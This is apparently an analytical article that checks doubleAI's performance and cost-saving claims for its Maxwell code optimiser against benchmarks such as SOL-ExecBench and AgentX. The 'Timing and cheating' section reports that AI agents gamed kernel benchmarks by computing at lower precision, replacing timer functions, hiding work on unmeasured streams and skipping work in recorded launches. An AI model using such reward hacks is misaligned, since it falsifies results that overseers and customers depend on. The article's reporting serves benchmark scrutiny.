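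pandas is a fairly easy library to beat. It runs on one machine and keeps its tables in memory, as Singh and colleagues point out, and it does most operations on a single core. On a processor with 16 cores, dividing the work perfectly would give 16×. Code that was also 2.4 times as efficient on each core would bring the total to 38×.

Several existing tools speed up pandas workloads. Daily Dose of DS's *Pandas vs. FireDucks Performance Comparison* reports figures from the makers of FireDucks, a pandas replacement developed by the Japanese company NEC. KDnuggets' *This Python Library Can Run Pandas Workloads Up to 20x Faster* reports a separate test of FireDucks. RAPIDS's *cuDF pandas Accelerator Mode* and NVIDIA's *3 pandas Workflows That Slowed to a Crawl on Large Datasets* give figures for cuDF, the Nvidia library behind cudf.pandas.

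| Tool | Speed-up over pandas | Workload | Change to the script | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 39× on average | 22 database queries | Rewrite | Daily Dose of DS |
| FireDucks | 50× on average | The same 22 queries | One line | Daily Dose of DS |
| FireDucks | 7.28× on average, 20.77× at best | Seven operations on 10 million rows | One line | KDnuggets |
| cuDF on a GPU | 150× | DuckDB's data benchmark, 5 GB | None | RAPIDS |
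| cuDF on a GPU | Up to 20× | Moving averages over 18 million rows of share prices | None | NVIDIA |
| cuDF on a GPU | Up to 30× | Text processing on 8 GB of data | None | NVIDIA |

Polars, which is free, averaged almost exactly the speed-up that doubleAI advertises. The tests differ, so their results can't be used to rank Maxwell against the other tools, but they show that 38× over pandas is ordinary for good modern software. Maxwell's convenience matters more than its speed-up, because Polars has its own commands, and Singh and colleagues describe moving a pandas program to another framework by hand as error-prone. FireDucks and cuDF also avoid most of that trouble, so a customer should compare Maxwell with them, or with the DuckDB database, on the customer's own pipeline.

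The table also shows that the speed-up depends heavily on the workload. FireDucks averaged 50× in one test and 7.28× in the other. A database query combines several operations, and a system that analyzes them together can discard unneeded rows before a slow join, while pandas carries out each step in full. Testing one operation at a time leaves much less work to avoid. cuDF's 150× also reflects a change of hardware, since it compares a Grace Hopper GPU with an Intel server processor.

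The version of pandas can also make a large difference. エンジニアノート's *pandas 2 から 3 への移行で CSV 読込が 10.9 倍高速化* (2026), a Japanese blog post about upgrading the library, reports timings for reading a 200,000-row file. pandas 2.3.3 took 134.1 milliseconds, while version 3.1.2 with the add-on library PyArrow took 12.3, a speed-up of 10.9×. For a pipeline that only read such files, a 38× speed-up over the old version would be only 3.5× over the new one.

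Upgrading pandas can also change results without raising an error. For example, converting a date to an integer may give a number a thousand times smaller, because the new version counts in microseconds by default and the old one counted in nanoseconds. A replacement that is equivalent to one version of pandas is therefore not equivalent to the other.

Large gains on chosen queries may not carry over to everyday scripts. *PandasBench* (2025) tested four pandas accelerators on 102 real notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). Modin ran 72 of them and sped up at most eight. Koalas ran 10 and Dask 4, and neither sped up any. Dias, which rewrites pandas code, sped up as many as 55, but some of its rewrites were wrong in ways that earlier studies had not noticed.

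Small tables probably explain part of this, because dividing a small job among many cores can take longer than running it on one. A company with gigabytes of data should see more benefit. Still, running Maxwell on all 102 of the public *PandasBench* notebooks would test its speed, as well as the claims that users don't have to change their code and that the rewritten programs are equivalent to the originals.

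### The 4.25× figure and SOL-ExecBench

For inference kernels, Constantin reports a gain of more than 4.5×, also from the company, while the product site has 4.25×. Neither source gives a reason for the difference of about 6%, but it could come from a second round of measurements or a slightly different set of kernels. Both figures differ more from the main results doubleAI reported in May, an average of 2.24× and a best case of 14.9×. The advertised figure may be an average over one group of kernels, a newer result, or a comparison with a slower baseline.

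The May results come from SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark that Nvidia researchers described in March. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", their term for the fastest time the hardware allows. To build the benchmark, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) started with 124 AI models, used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from them, and selected 235 problems for the B200, a Blackwell GPU.

| Problem set | Problems | Content |
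|---|---|---|
| L1 | 94 | Single operations |
| L2 | 82 | Several operations combined, such as a whole layer of a model |
| Quant | 33 | Operations on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers |
| FlashInfer-Bench | 26 | Operations from systems that serve language models |

doubleAI calls these some of the hardest kernels in production models, but Lin and colleagues sampled them mainly for variety. Nor are they all inference kernels, since 46 of the problems are backward passes, which models need only in training.

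After a day of advance search, WarpSpeed beat the optimised baseline on 90% of the problems. Each problem usually has around sixteen table sizes, all public, so WarpSpeed could fit its code to them. This partly matches Maxwell's intended use, because a running program would also reveal its sizes. But the result doesn't show how WarpSpeed performs on sizes it hasn't seen. AgentKernelArena, a benchmark from the chip company AMD, does test kernels on unseen configurations, according to Turing, which has built its own kernel benchmark.

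### What the baseline represents

Each problem in SOL-ExecBench has a reference program and a scoring baseline. The reference defines the right answer, and the researchers wrote it in plain PyTorch to be readable. To get the baseline, they had AI agents speed up the reference over several rounds and kept the fastest valid version. In the median case, the baseline was 2.0 to 3.4 times closer to the hardware limit than the reference, depending on the problem set. doubleAI's 2.24× is measured against the baseline, so it is more impressive than 2.24× over the reference would be.

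But Nvidia allowed those agents to use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. PyTorch calls some excellent hand-written routines, but writing directly for the GPU, as WarpSpeed could, gives far more control. The baselines are weaker than the best work of Nvidia's kernel engineers, which the phrase "NVIDIA's optimised baselines" could easily suggest. Even for the operations taken from real serving systems, the baseline is a PyTorch version, not the specialised kernel that the serving system uses.

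Production code can be much harder to beat. Turing reports that on FastKernels, a benchmark from the data company Snowflake, the strongest agent reached 0.94× against production baselines, meaning its code was slightly slower. That was a different agent on different problems, so the result doesn't imply that WarpSpeed would also be slower. But it does mean that a speed-up over PyTorch is weak evidence of a speed-up for a customer who already runs well-tuned kernels.

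The hardware limit gives a more stable comparison. Lin and colleagues calculate it as

T_SOL = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

One example multiplies two tables and adds a third. It must move about 126 megabytes and do about 54 billion operations. The B200 can move 8 terabytes a second, so moving the data would take 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so no kernel for this problem should finish faster than that.

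From this limit they derive a score for a kernel that takes time T_k when the baseline takes T_b:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50. A kernel that takes 60 is 1.67 times as fast as the baseline and scores 0.83, because it is close to the limit. If the limit were 5 microseconds, a kernel that took 50 would be twice as fast as the baseline but score only 0.68, because it would still take ten times as long as the limit. In Nvidia's own experiment, speed-up over the reference had almost no correlation with distance from the limit.

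doubleAI's best case looks different in this light. The 14.9× is for a form of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, using Nvidia's 4-bit number format NVFP4. According to doubleAI, the new kernel runs essentially at the limit. The baseline must then have taken about 14.9 times the minimum, probably because PyTorch offers little ready-made support for 4-bit attention. Reaching the limit is excellent engineering, and it would have been just as excellent if the baseline had been twice as fast and the headline 7.5×.

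Nvidia's tool calculates the limit from the sizes of the tables and ignores the values in them, a weakness that matters for a system like Maxwell. If most of the numbers in a table are always zero, a kernel that skips them can legitimately finish sooner than the "speed of light". The benchmark treats such a time as a reason to look for cheating.

### Timing and cheating

To avoid false speed-ups, Nvidia's benchmark program locks the GPU's clock at 1,500 megahertz. It runs each kernel ten times to warm up, then times 50 runs, and repeats this three times. Before every timed run, it clears the GPU's cache and copies the inputs to new addresses. Each submission runs in its own process, so it can't interfere with the next one.

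These precautions make results repeatable but somewhat less realistic. In a working model, a kernel often reads data that the previous kernel has just written and that may still be in the cache, so the kernel's advantage could be larger or smaller there than in these tests.

Many of the precautions exist because AI agents cheated. Nvidia's agents made roughly 4,060 submissions while producing the baselines, and the checks rejected 589 of them, or 14.5%. The most common form of cheating, in 259 kernels, was to calculate with fewer digits than the problem required and convert the result back. Another 134 replaced functions that the timer relied on, and 100 moved work to a stream (a queue of GPU work) that the timer didn't measure. One kernel ran correctly while the program was recording a sequence of launches but was left out of the recording, so the timed replays did no work and the correct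 answer was already in memory.

The March version of the benchmark guarded against hidden streams by forbidding extra streams. By May, according to doubleAI, the benchmark used a tracing tool that records when each kernel starts and stops on every stream. This closes the loophole more thoroughly, but results from different months may not have gone through the same checks.

The correctness checks are less strict than the timing. They compare a kernel's output with the reference on several sets of random inputs and accept differences within a tolerance. For most problems, the researchers set that tolerance by running the reference repeatedly and adding a 25% margin. Another setting is the share of output numbers that must match. If that share were 99% for a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a kernel could skip the last row and still pass, because only 0.1% of the numbers would be wrong.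 Random inputs may also miss rare failures like the one in softmax.

doubleAI examined these checks in its May post and concluded that some of the kernels Cursor had submitted contained such tricks, known as reward hacks. The benchmark had accepted them. doubleAI has an obvious interest in finding fault with a rival's entries, but it also acknowledged that its own system had optimised against the same checks. Passing them is therefore fairly weak evidence that a WarpSpeed kernel is correct.

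### Rival entries and the choice of average

Cursor's agents, the first major entry, beat the baseline on 63% of the problems (about 148) in April, with an average speed-up of 1.38×. WarpSpeed beat its baseline on about 212 a month later. The two baselines are probably the same, because doubleAI compares the systems problem by problem and gives both results against the optimised baseline. doubleAI took one day and Cursor took three weeks, but these times are harder to compare without knowing how many GPUs and agents each company used.

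In May, doubleAI led all four problem sets, but the standings changed quickly, and by July agents from Databricks led one of the benchmark's tracks. Later speed-ups may also not be comparable with earlier ones. Lin and colleagues kept their baselines private in the first release and said that they might replace them with faster ones, which would lower a kernel's measured speed-up even if the kernel ran just as fast as before.

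The average speed-up also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a system speeds up nine kernels by 1.2× and a tenth by 14.9×, and that all ten originally took the same time. The mean of the ten speed-ups is about 2.57×, but the total time to run all ten improves by only about 1.32×.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 14.9× |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.57× |
| Geometric mean | 1.54× |
| Total old time divided by total new time | 1.32× |
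| Median | 1.2× |

All five figures are correct. The maximum is the speed-up on the most favourable problem, and the median is the speed-up on a typical one. Somebody who runs each kernel equally often would get an overall speed-up of 1.32×, the fourth figure, because the nine slow kernels now take up nearly all of the total running time.

The 14.9× kernel adds only about 0.06 to an arithmetic mean over 235 problems, so one exceptional kernel can't explain doubleAI's 2.24× average, but a group of them could. If half the kernels had barely improved and the other half had become 3.5 times as fast, the arithmetic mean would be about the same, and the median could be close to 1×. The kind of average also affects the comparison with Cursor. If both figures are geometric means over the same problems, WarpSpeed's kernels were typically 1.62 times as fast as Cursor's. If they are arithmetic means,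 their ratio doesn't show how much faster WarpSpeed's kernels typically were.

The product site doesn't state whether the 38× speed-up on data pipelines is an average or a best case. In the KDnuggets test of FireDucks, the best result was nearly three times the average. If 38× is a best case and the same ratio holds, doubleAI's average speed-up would be about 13×.

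## Speed-ups on complete AI services

How much a faster kernel speeds up a whole service depends on the share of running time the service spends in that kernel. doubleAI advertises kernels that run 4.25 times as fast. That gain would make a service 1.87 times as fast if the original kernels took 61% of its running time, but only 1.18 times as fast if they took 20%. doubleAI has published measurements of two complete services, the video generator LTX-2.5 and the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These measurements are a better guide to what a customer might gain than an average speed-up across kernels.

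### Video generation with LTX-2.5

The company LTX released LTX-2.5 with open weights in August 2026, so anyone can download and run the model. According to doubleAI, LTX's own pipeline took 250 seconds to generate a 4K clip on two B200 GPUs, and 134 seconds with Maxwell.

Like most video generators, LTX-2.5 starts from random noise and turns it into a clip over a series of steps. At each step, attention relates parts of the clip to one another. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so if every part is compared with every other, attention needs 81 times as much arithmetic. This makes attention an obvious thing to optimize, but LTX had already worked on it, and the baseline was probably a good one. doubleAI describes a pipeline that LTX had compiled from end to end and split across the GPUs, with a hand-written attention kernel for decoding (normally the stage that turns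 a video model's compressed output into frames). van Weelie (2026), in *LTX releases LTX-2.5*, reports that the model could make a 10-second clip at 720p in 6.8 seconds on two GB200 GPUs.

LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026) reports comparable figures for another video model. Engineers made the model run 1.85 to 1.95 times as fast as it does in Diffusers, a general-purpose library, while doing exactly the same denoising work. They reached 6.24× only by approximating, and the approximate clips scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Maxwell's 1.87× is therefore achievable with exact methods, though a speed-up of that size is harder to achieve over a tuned pipeline than over Diffusers, and approximation would make it much easier.

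doubleAI plays the two finished LTX clips on its product site but doesn't state there that they are identical. It does state this for the Whisper transcripts and the network analysis. It also doesn't identify the code that Maxwell changed. The company's general promise of formal equivalence presumably extends to LTX, but any small numerical differences it allows could grow over many denoising steps. A proper check would start both versions from the same noise and compare every frame, as well as the soundtracks, since LTX-2.5 generates video and sound together (Corvoysier, 2026, *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*).

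LTX has publicly backed the result. Constantin relays a Wall Street Journal report that LTX found its model inference had doubled in speed, and quotes LTX's Zeev Farbman on how "halving the GPU time" helps the company's costs. The drop from 250 seconds to 134 is a 46% saving, slightly less than half. LTX is a featured customer and therefore not neutral, but its engineers know the pipeline and can easily time a clip, so its confirmation is better support than doubleAI has for most of its figures.

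It isn't clear from the timings whether Maxwell rewrote the code during the run. Denoising repeats nearly the same computation at every step, so a live system could observe the early steps and speed up the later ones. If the old code had run for the first minute, the new code would have needed to be about 2.6 times as fast to finish in 134 seconds. But a company that makes clips all day would want to reuse the faster code for later clips, and doubleAI may well have prepared it before the recorded run.

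### Throughput and waiting time

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came out in September 2026, also with open weights. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 552 billion parameters for each token. A company that offers such a model to many users needs a serving engine, software that collects requests, runs them on GPUs in groups and returns the answers. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines.

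The model reads the prompt during prefill, then produces the answer one token at a time during decoding. A store called the KV cache holds intermediate results for the text already read, so the engine doesn't have to read it again on the next turn. DeepSeek's off-peak prices give an idea of how much work this saves. A million new input tokens cost $0.15, and a million already in the cache cost $0.003.

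Throughput is the number of tokens the engine produces per second for all users together, usually divided by the number of GPUs. Time to first token is how long a user waits before the answer begins. End-to-end latency runs until the answer is complete, and is roughly

time to first token + (output tokens / streaming speed)

A 413-token answer that streams at 100 tokens a second after a one-second wait has a latency of 5.1 seconds, so the user effectively gets 81 tokens a second. Cutting the wait to 0.2 seconds raises that to 95, even though the answer streams no faster.

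An engine can usually raise its throughput by handling requests in larger groups, because the GPU fetches the model's parameters from memory once for the whole group. But users then wait longer for each token. A single number can't show this trade-off, so benchmarks measure an engine at many levels of load.

### The AgentX benchmark

doubleAI used AgentX, a benchmark from the research company SemiAnalysis. It measures how well an engine serves coding agents, whose requests look very different from a person's chat messages. In runs of DeepSeek's V4 models, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found a median input of 88,000 tokens and a median output of only 413. An agent sends its whole history again on every turn, with a little new material at the end.

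The benchmark draws on 393 Claude Code sessions whose users agreed to share them. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, a proxy between the agent and the model recorded when each request arrived and finished, how many tokens went in and out, and which agent or subagent sent it. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* covers the later steps. SemiAnalysis removes the prompts, source code and tool results, and represents each input as a chain of 64-token blocks. A program fills the blocks with synthetic text, using the same text wherever two requests in a session shared a beginning. It then rebuilds the order of the requests, including parallel subagents and the pauses while tools ran. After a warm-up that fills the cache, the benchmark measures the engine for one hour at each level of load.

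AgentX therefore replays the structure of real sessions but not their content. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, such a benchmark measures latency, throughput, cache reuse and cost, not whether an agent fixed a bug. An engine that saved time by calculating with fewer digits could score well while giving slightly worse answers, so a good AgentX result is no evidence that two engines give equivalent answers.

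### Results on B200 GPUs

doubleAI ran the benchmark itself. The speeds per user in the table include the wait for the first token and are 90th-percentile figures, which describe the slower requests rather than the typical one.

| Load | Gain with Maxwell | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session | 31% faster per user | Best published B200 setup |
| 8 sessions | 32% faster per user | Best published B200 setup |
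| 16 sessions | 28% faster per user | Best published B200 setup |
| 128 sessions | About 2× as fast per user | vLLM |
| Each engine's peak | 3× the throughput | vLLM |
| Each engine's peak | Nearly 2× the throughput per GPU | Best published B200 setup |

The headline 3× speed-up is relative to vLLM, which was evidently not the best engine at high load. The gain over the best published setup, presumably SGLang's, is nearly 2×. The engines also peak at different loads. With 1,024 sessions, Maxwell's engine produces nearly 5,000 tokens a second per GPU, and each agent receives about 40 tokens a second.

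Much of the gain at 128 sessions could come from shorter waits. doubleAI reports that nine out of ten requests to its engine get their first token within about 0.2 seconds at any load up to 128 sessions, while vLLM and SGLang can take more than a second under load. If a six-second turn includes a three-second wait, cutting the wait to 0.2 seconds makes the turn 1.9 times as fast with no change in streaming speed. Better scheduling might shorten the wait that much without any new machine code. A single session has little or no queue, so the 31% gain there is probably a better guide to how much faster the code itself is.

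An engine can start answering an 88,000-token request in 0.2 seconds only if it has kept nearly all of the earlier text in its cache. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* reports that over 95% of the input in AgentX is cached. That leaves at most 4,400 new tokens in a median request, which the engine would have to process at 22,000 tokens a second. If it had dropped the cache to make room for other sessions, it would have to process 440,000 a second. An engine's memory management can therefore matter as much as the speed of its kernels.

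doubleAI also estimated the highest throughput that a B200 could reach at each load, given its memory bandwidth, its arithmetic rate and the time agents spend waiting for tools. Its engine came within about 10% of this limit from 64 to 256 sessions, and matched it at 64. This sounds as though almost nothing remains to gain, but tool pauses make the limit easier to approach. Suppose an agent's tools take 10 seconds per turn and the best possible response takes 4. An engine that responds in 5 seconds completes a turn every 15 seconds instead of every 14, so it reaches 93% of the maximum throughput although its responses take 25% longer than they need to. The limit is also doubleAI's own estimate, and an engine that lands exactly on it may mean that the estimate is slightly low.

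### How well the other engines were tuned

vLLM and SGLang were not easy targets. SemiAnalysis built AgentX partly to push developers towards this kind of workload, and it counts more than 70 resulting changes to open-source serving software. vLLM (2026) describes one part of its own tuning. Models like DeepSeek's mix several types of attention, whose cached data differ in size and in how long the engine needs them. vLLM keeps all of these in one shared pool of memory, so that it can reassign space on demand instead of dividing it up in advance.

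In agent sessions the context has a different length on almost every request, so an engine that compiles a kernel for each length will be compiling constantly. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* reports that SGLang's developers instead passed the length to a single kernel as an ordinary input. This raised throughput at 384 sessions by 26.75% and improved the average time to first token by 36.25%. A system like Maxwell, which fits code to the data it observes, could likewise lose speed by specialising on a value that changes this often.

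doubleAI's comparison is generous to its rivals in one respect. Its main chart joins the best published results, each tuned for one load, into a single line that no actual vLLM server would follow as its traffic rose and fell. If Maxwell's engine covers the whole range without anyone reconfiguring it, its advantage on a real service with changing traffic would be larger than the chart implies.

The claim about capacity is weaker. doubleAI writes that published results on B200s stop at 128 sessions for vLLM and 256 for SGLang, that vLLM crashes at 512 and above, and that its own engine serves four times as many agents as any published run. But SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Tutorial* lists vLLM results on B200s for up to 576 sessions, dated 5 November, six days before doubleAI's post. Those results may come from a server with more GPUs or from a newer version of vLLM. If they are comparable, doubleAI's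 engine serves 1.8 times as many agents, not four times.

Any lead in this field may also be brief. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that single-agent speed on a GB300 rack rose from 596 to 848 tokens a second in about a month. This 42% gain exceeds Maxwell's lead at one session, although it was on different hardware. In August, an AMD chip that had matched the B200 on performance per dollar for a larger DeepSeek model lost that position within a week, after new work on vLLM.

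vLLM, SGLang and SemiAnalysis do not appear to have responded publicly to doubleAI's results. SemiAnalysis' list of AgentX runs, which extends to the end of November, has no entry for Maxwell.

### The comparison with GB300

doubleAI's post, "GB300 speed on B200 hardware", compares its engine with runs on the GB300, a newer and stronger Nvidia chip. The company had optimised its engine for four B200s, so it looked at every GB300 run on SemiAnalysis' site that used up to four GPUs, and found its own engine faster.

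doubleAI calculated throughput per GPU by counting every GPU in a setup. Some operators use separate GPUs for prefill and decoding. doubleAI writes that SemiAnalysis' site divides the throughput of such setups by the number of decoding GPUs alone, which makes them look 1.4 to 2.5 times better. If one GPU handles prefill and two handle decoding, and together they produce 6,000 tokens a second, the site would show 3,000 per GPU and doubleAI would show 2,000. doubleAI's figure is more useful because the operator has to pay for all three GPUs.

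The limit of four GPUs does more to favour the B200. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks that connect 72 GPUs with fast links, so a model can spread across many of them. With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times as much throughput on GB300 racks as on racks of the older GB200. It attributed this to the GB300's extra memory, 288 gigabytes per GPU compared with 192, which made room to spread the model more widely. A comparison on four GPUs leaves out such setups, so it is fair to a customer who wants to rent four GPUs but doesn't show that a large operator could buy B200s and match a GB300 rack.

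Even on four GPUs, the GB300 has an advantage in memory. At four bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes up about 276 gigabytes. That leaves about 880 gigabytes for the cache and other data on four GB300s, but 490 on four B200s (a B200 has about as much memory as a GB200). The B200s' win with so much less free memory suggests either that their engine is very good or that the GB300's software is still immature. SemiAnalysis found a similar problem with another model, MiniMax M3, on which B200 and B300 servers beat the corresponding racks because the software that directs requests around a rack had become the bottleneck.

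doubleAI's claim to beat all comparable published GB300 setups also applies only to 11 November. SemiAnalysis has since listed newer GB300 runs, dated 13, 20 and 24 November.

### A live rewrite or a new engine

doubleAI calls the result of its DeepSeek work "Maxwell's engine", which suggests a purpose-built engine rather than an existing one that Maxwell improved during a run.

The crashes also hint that Maxwell wrote a new engine, or heavily rebuilt an old one, before the test. If vLLM fails at 512 sessions and Maxwell's engine runs at 1,024, they behave differently, and a faithful rewrite would normally keep the original's faults. A rewrite that used less memory might avoid a crash caused by running out of it. But how an engine chooses which request to run next and which cached text to keep is part of its overall design, and large changes to that are easier to explain by work done before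 the test.

The post's section on dynamic adaptation doesn't establish whether Maxwell rewrote code live, which would mean devising and installing new machine code while the agents were connected. An engine can also adapt to a changing load by switching between kernels prepared in advance.

An official AgentX run could help distinguish the two, because SemiAnalysis publishes request-by-request records for the runs on its site. If Maxwell started from an ordinary engine and improved it live, responses at a constant load should get faster during the hour. If they were as fast in the first minute as later, Maxwell must have found the code beforehand or during the warm-up.

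doubleAI plans a release on OpenRouter that would allow a different kind of check. Several companies host the same model there, and OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) has sections on their performance and uptime. Developers could send the same requests to Maxwell's version and the others, and compare the answers as well as the speed. They would still have to allow for differences in hardware and load, because a lightly used server can be fast with any engine.

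## From faster code to a smaller bill

Cloud companies mostly rent out processors by the hour or the second, so code that finishes sooner can cost less to run. If cost is proportional to running time, a speed-up of *s* saves this share of the old cost:

1 − 1/*s*

A 2× speed-up cuts the bill by 50%, 4× by 75% and 38× by 97%. The first gains therefore save the most, and going from 10× to 38× saves only another 7% of the original bill.

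Constantin reports that doubleAI told the Wall Street Journal one early customer had cut its compute costs by 67%. This is the largest saving the company has announced. If it came entirely from shorter running times, the code became about three times as fast.

### The customer with the 67% saving

doubleAI has not named this customer, and the press reports don't give its workload, its processors, the size of its bill or the period of the comparison. It is probably not LTX, whose 1.87× speed-up would save 46%. A Korean news article, 마 (2026), in *"GPU 비용 67% 깎는다"…엔비디아가 픽한 '더블AI', 컴퓨팅 비용 줄이는 AI 기술 공개*, describes the 67% as a cut in the customer's total computing costs. Constantin's wording leaves open whether it covers the total or only the programs that Maxwell worked on.

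A customer can also save 67% with less than a 3× speed-up. If code runs 1.5 times as fast on a chip with half the hourly price, it costs a third as much to run. doubleAI promotes this kind of switch when it advertises GB300 speed on the older B200.

doubleAI also chose which customer to mention. It hasn't disclosed how many early customers there were or how much the others saved, so 67% is better evidence of what Maxwell can save than of what a new customer should expect.

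### Amdahl's law

Most speed-ups apply to only part of a program. Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up as

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the fraction of the old running time that the improved part took, and *s* is the speed-up of that part.

If the 38× speed-up that doubleAI advertises for data pipelines applied to 80% of a 100-minute job, those 80 minutes would shrink to 2.1 and the other 20 would stay the same. The whole job would take 22.1 minutes, about 4.5 times as fast as before. Even if the improved part took no time, the job would still take 20 minutes, so the overall speed-up could not exceed 5×.

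The saving is *p* × (1 − 1/*s*), which the table gives for doubleAI's two advertised speed-ups.

| Share of the old cost that speeds up | Saving at 4.25× | Saving at 38× | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% | 49% | 50% |
| 80% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| 90% | 69% | 88% | 90% |

A customer who wants to predict the saving should therefore measure *p* first. A 4.25× speed-up saves more when *p* is 80% than any speed-up could when *p* is 50%.

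The law also means that the 67% reduction was harder to achieve if it refers to the customer's total bill. If Maxwell worked on programs that made up 80% of the bill, it had to make them about six times as fast. If they made up less than 67%, no speed-up could have been enough.

In large AI systems, communication between chips is often the part that faster code doesn't speed up. Nexithon Technologies' *Turba Labs Wants to Double AI Compute* (2026) gives the example of a step with 60 milliseconds of computing and 40 of communication. Doubling the computing speed makes the whole step only 1.43 times as fast.

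Faster code can also cut costs without noticeably shortening users' waits. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to AI models, has a new version in the programming language Rust. Its developers report that this version adds 0.05 milliseconds to each request, compared with 7.5 for the Python version. If the model takes five seconds to answer, the user gets the answer 0.15% sooner. But the new version handles 6,782 requests a second, up from 453, so a company with many gateway servers could turn most of them off.

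### Savings that never reach the bill

For faster code to reduce the bill, someone has to turn off the servers that are no longer needed. Suppose a company keeps ten servers for its daily peak, and they are busy 30% of the time on average. If the code runs twice as fast, the ten servers are busy 15% of the time but cost the same. Many cloud systems can remove idle servers automatically, but a company that owns its machines saves only some electricity until it would otherwise have bought more machines. A small service may also need two servers in case one fails, however little work they do.

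Reserved capacity delays the saving further. Cloud companies give discounts to customers who commit to a certain amount of computing for one or three years, and those customers pay for it whether or not they use it. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic has $800 billion in contracts for AI chips. Faster code would let Anthropic do more with those chips, but it wouldn't reduce what Anthropic has already agreed to pay.

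According to the same filing, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Even if a system cut the cost of serving by 67%, the total would fall by at most 22%.

Storage and network delays also limit the saving, because a machine waiting for a file costs as much per hour as one doing arithmetic. Some bills don't depend on running time. Many cloud databases charge by the amount of data a query reads, and companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token.

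Running Maxwell also costs money, starting with the processor time that profiling takes. doubleAI may pay for the search itself, since it reportedly spent half of the money it had raised on 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips to run its own models.

### Charging a share of the savings

Shashua did not disclose what share of the savings doubleAI will charge, according to Constantin, and the product site lists no prices. In one example of the plan, a customer's GPU bill falls from $10 million to $6 million, and doubleAI receives part of the $4 million saved. If the share were 25%, doubleAI would get $1 million and the customer would pay $7 million in all, reducing its net saving from 40% to 30%. At the same share, a customer whose GPU bill fell by 67% would save about 50% after paying doubleAI.

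This arrangement appeals to customers because they owe nothing if Maxwell saves nothing. It also gives doubleAI a reason to work on the code that costs the most to run, since a 38× speed-up on a program that rarely runs would earn the company almost nothing.

doubleAI has to cover the cost of its searches from these fees. It hasn't published that cost for any customer's program, but Shashua told Globes that solving the longest path problem had cost no more than $2,000. If optimising a program cost the same, halved its running costs and earned doubleAI 25% of the saving, the fees would cover the search once the program had used $16,000 worth of computing at the old rate. A large AI service would reach that quickly, but many office scripts never would.

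A customer's fee depends on the order in which it makes improvements. Suppose a free library would cut the $10 million bill to $7 million, and Maxwell could then cut it to $6 million. A customer who installs the library first owes doubleAI a quarter of the last $1 million saved, or $250,000. A customer who starts with Maxwell and reaches the same $6 million owes a quarter of the full $4 million saved, or $1 million. Customers should therefore upgrade old software and try the free alternatives before anyone measures the starting point. They should also ask how many years the fee lasts, which doubleAI hasn't announced.

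### Estimating the bill without Maxwell

The fee depends on what the customer would have paid without Maxwell, which can only be estimated. This is easy in the first week but harder after a year, because the traffic, the prices and the software will all have changed.

Suppose a service handled 100 million requests a month before Maxwell, using 50,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, for a monthly bill of $100,000. A year later, its code runs 2.5 times as fast, and it handles 250 million requests in the same 50,000 hours. But the hourly price has risen by 60%, as the rent of an Nvidia H100 did in a year according to SemiAnalysis figures that 마 cites, so the monthly bill is now $160,000.

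| Basis for the bill without Maxwell | Estimated bill | Saving | Fee at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's bill | $100,000 | None | None |
| This year's requests at last year's price | $250,000 | $90,000 | $22,500 |
| This year's requests and price | $400,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| The same, with a free update that makes the old code 1.25 times as fast | $320,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |

The third basis is reasonable if the serving software would otherwise have stayed the same, but it seldom does. A single change to SGLang raised its throughput by more than 25%, and the next free update could do the same. Leaving such updates out of the estimate would favor doubleAI over the customer.

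Companies that improve a building's heating for a share of the energy saved have had this problem for decades. Their contracts often adjust the old energy bill for the weather and for changes in how people use the building. A computing contract could use the cost per request. *You Can't Trust Your AI Bill. And Neither Can I* (Peterson, 2026) discusses this approach, known as unit economics, as a way to understand AI spending. But requests change too, and if users start sending shorter prompts, the cost per request falls even if Maxwell has made nothing faster.

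A better method would be to keep a random 2% of requests on the original code and compare the two groups on the same hardware. Maxwell has to keep the original code available anyway, in case a guard fails. In this example the comparison would add 3% to the service's computing. It would account for changes in traffic and prices, and also for free updates if somebody installed them in the 2% group. It still couldn't measure the improvements the customer's engineers would have made if they hadn't left the job to Maxwell.

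### Rewriting the source code once

A company can also have a general coding agent rewrite a slow program, then run the new version like any other software. A recent example is Anthropic's Messages API, which customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps use to reach Claude. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the API from Python to Rust, a compiled language. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the new version uses about 70% less CPU time per request.

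That equals a speed-up of about 3.3×, slightly more than doubleAI's best announced customer result implies. But the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's covers only CPU time, and the GPUs and other chips that run Claude presumably cost far more than the CPUs that handle its requests. Still, the rewrite shows how much a company can save by replacing Python in a busy service, without rewriting machine code while the program runs.

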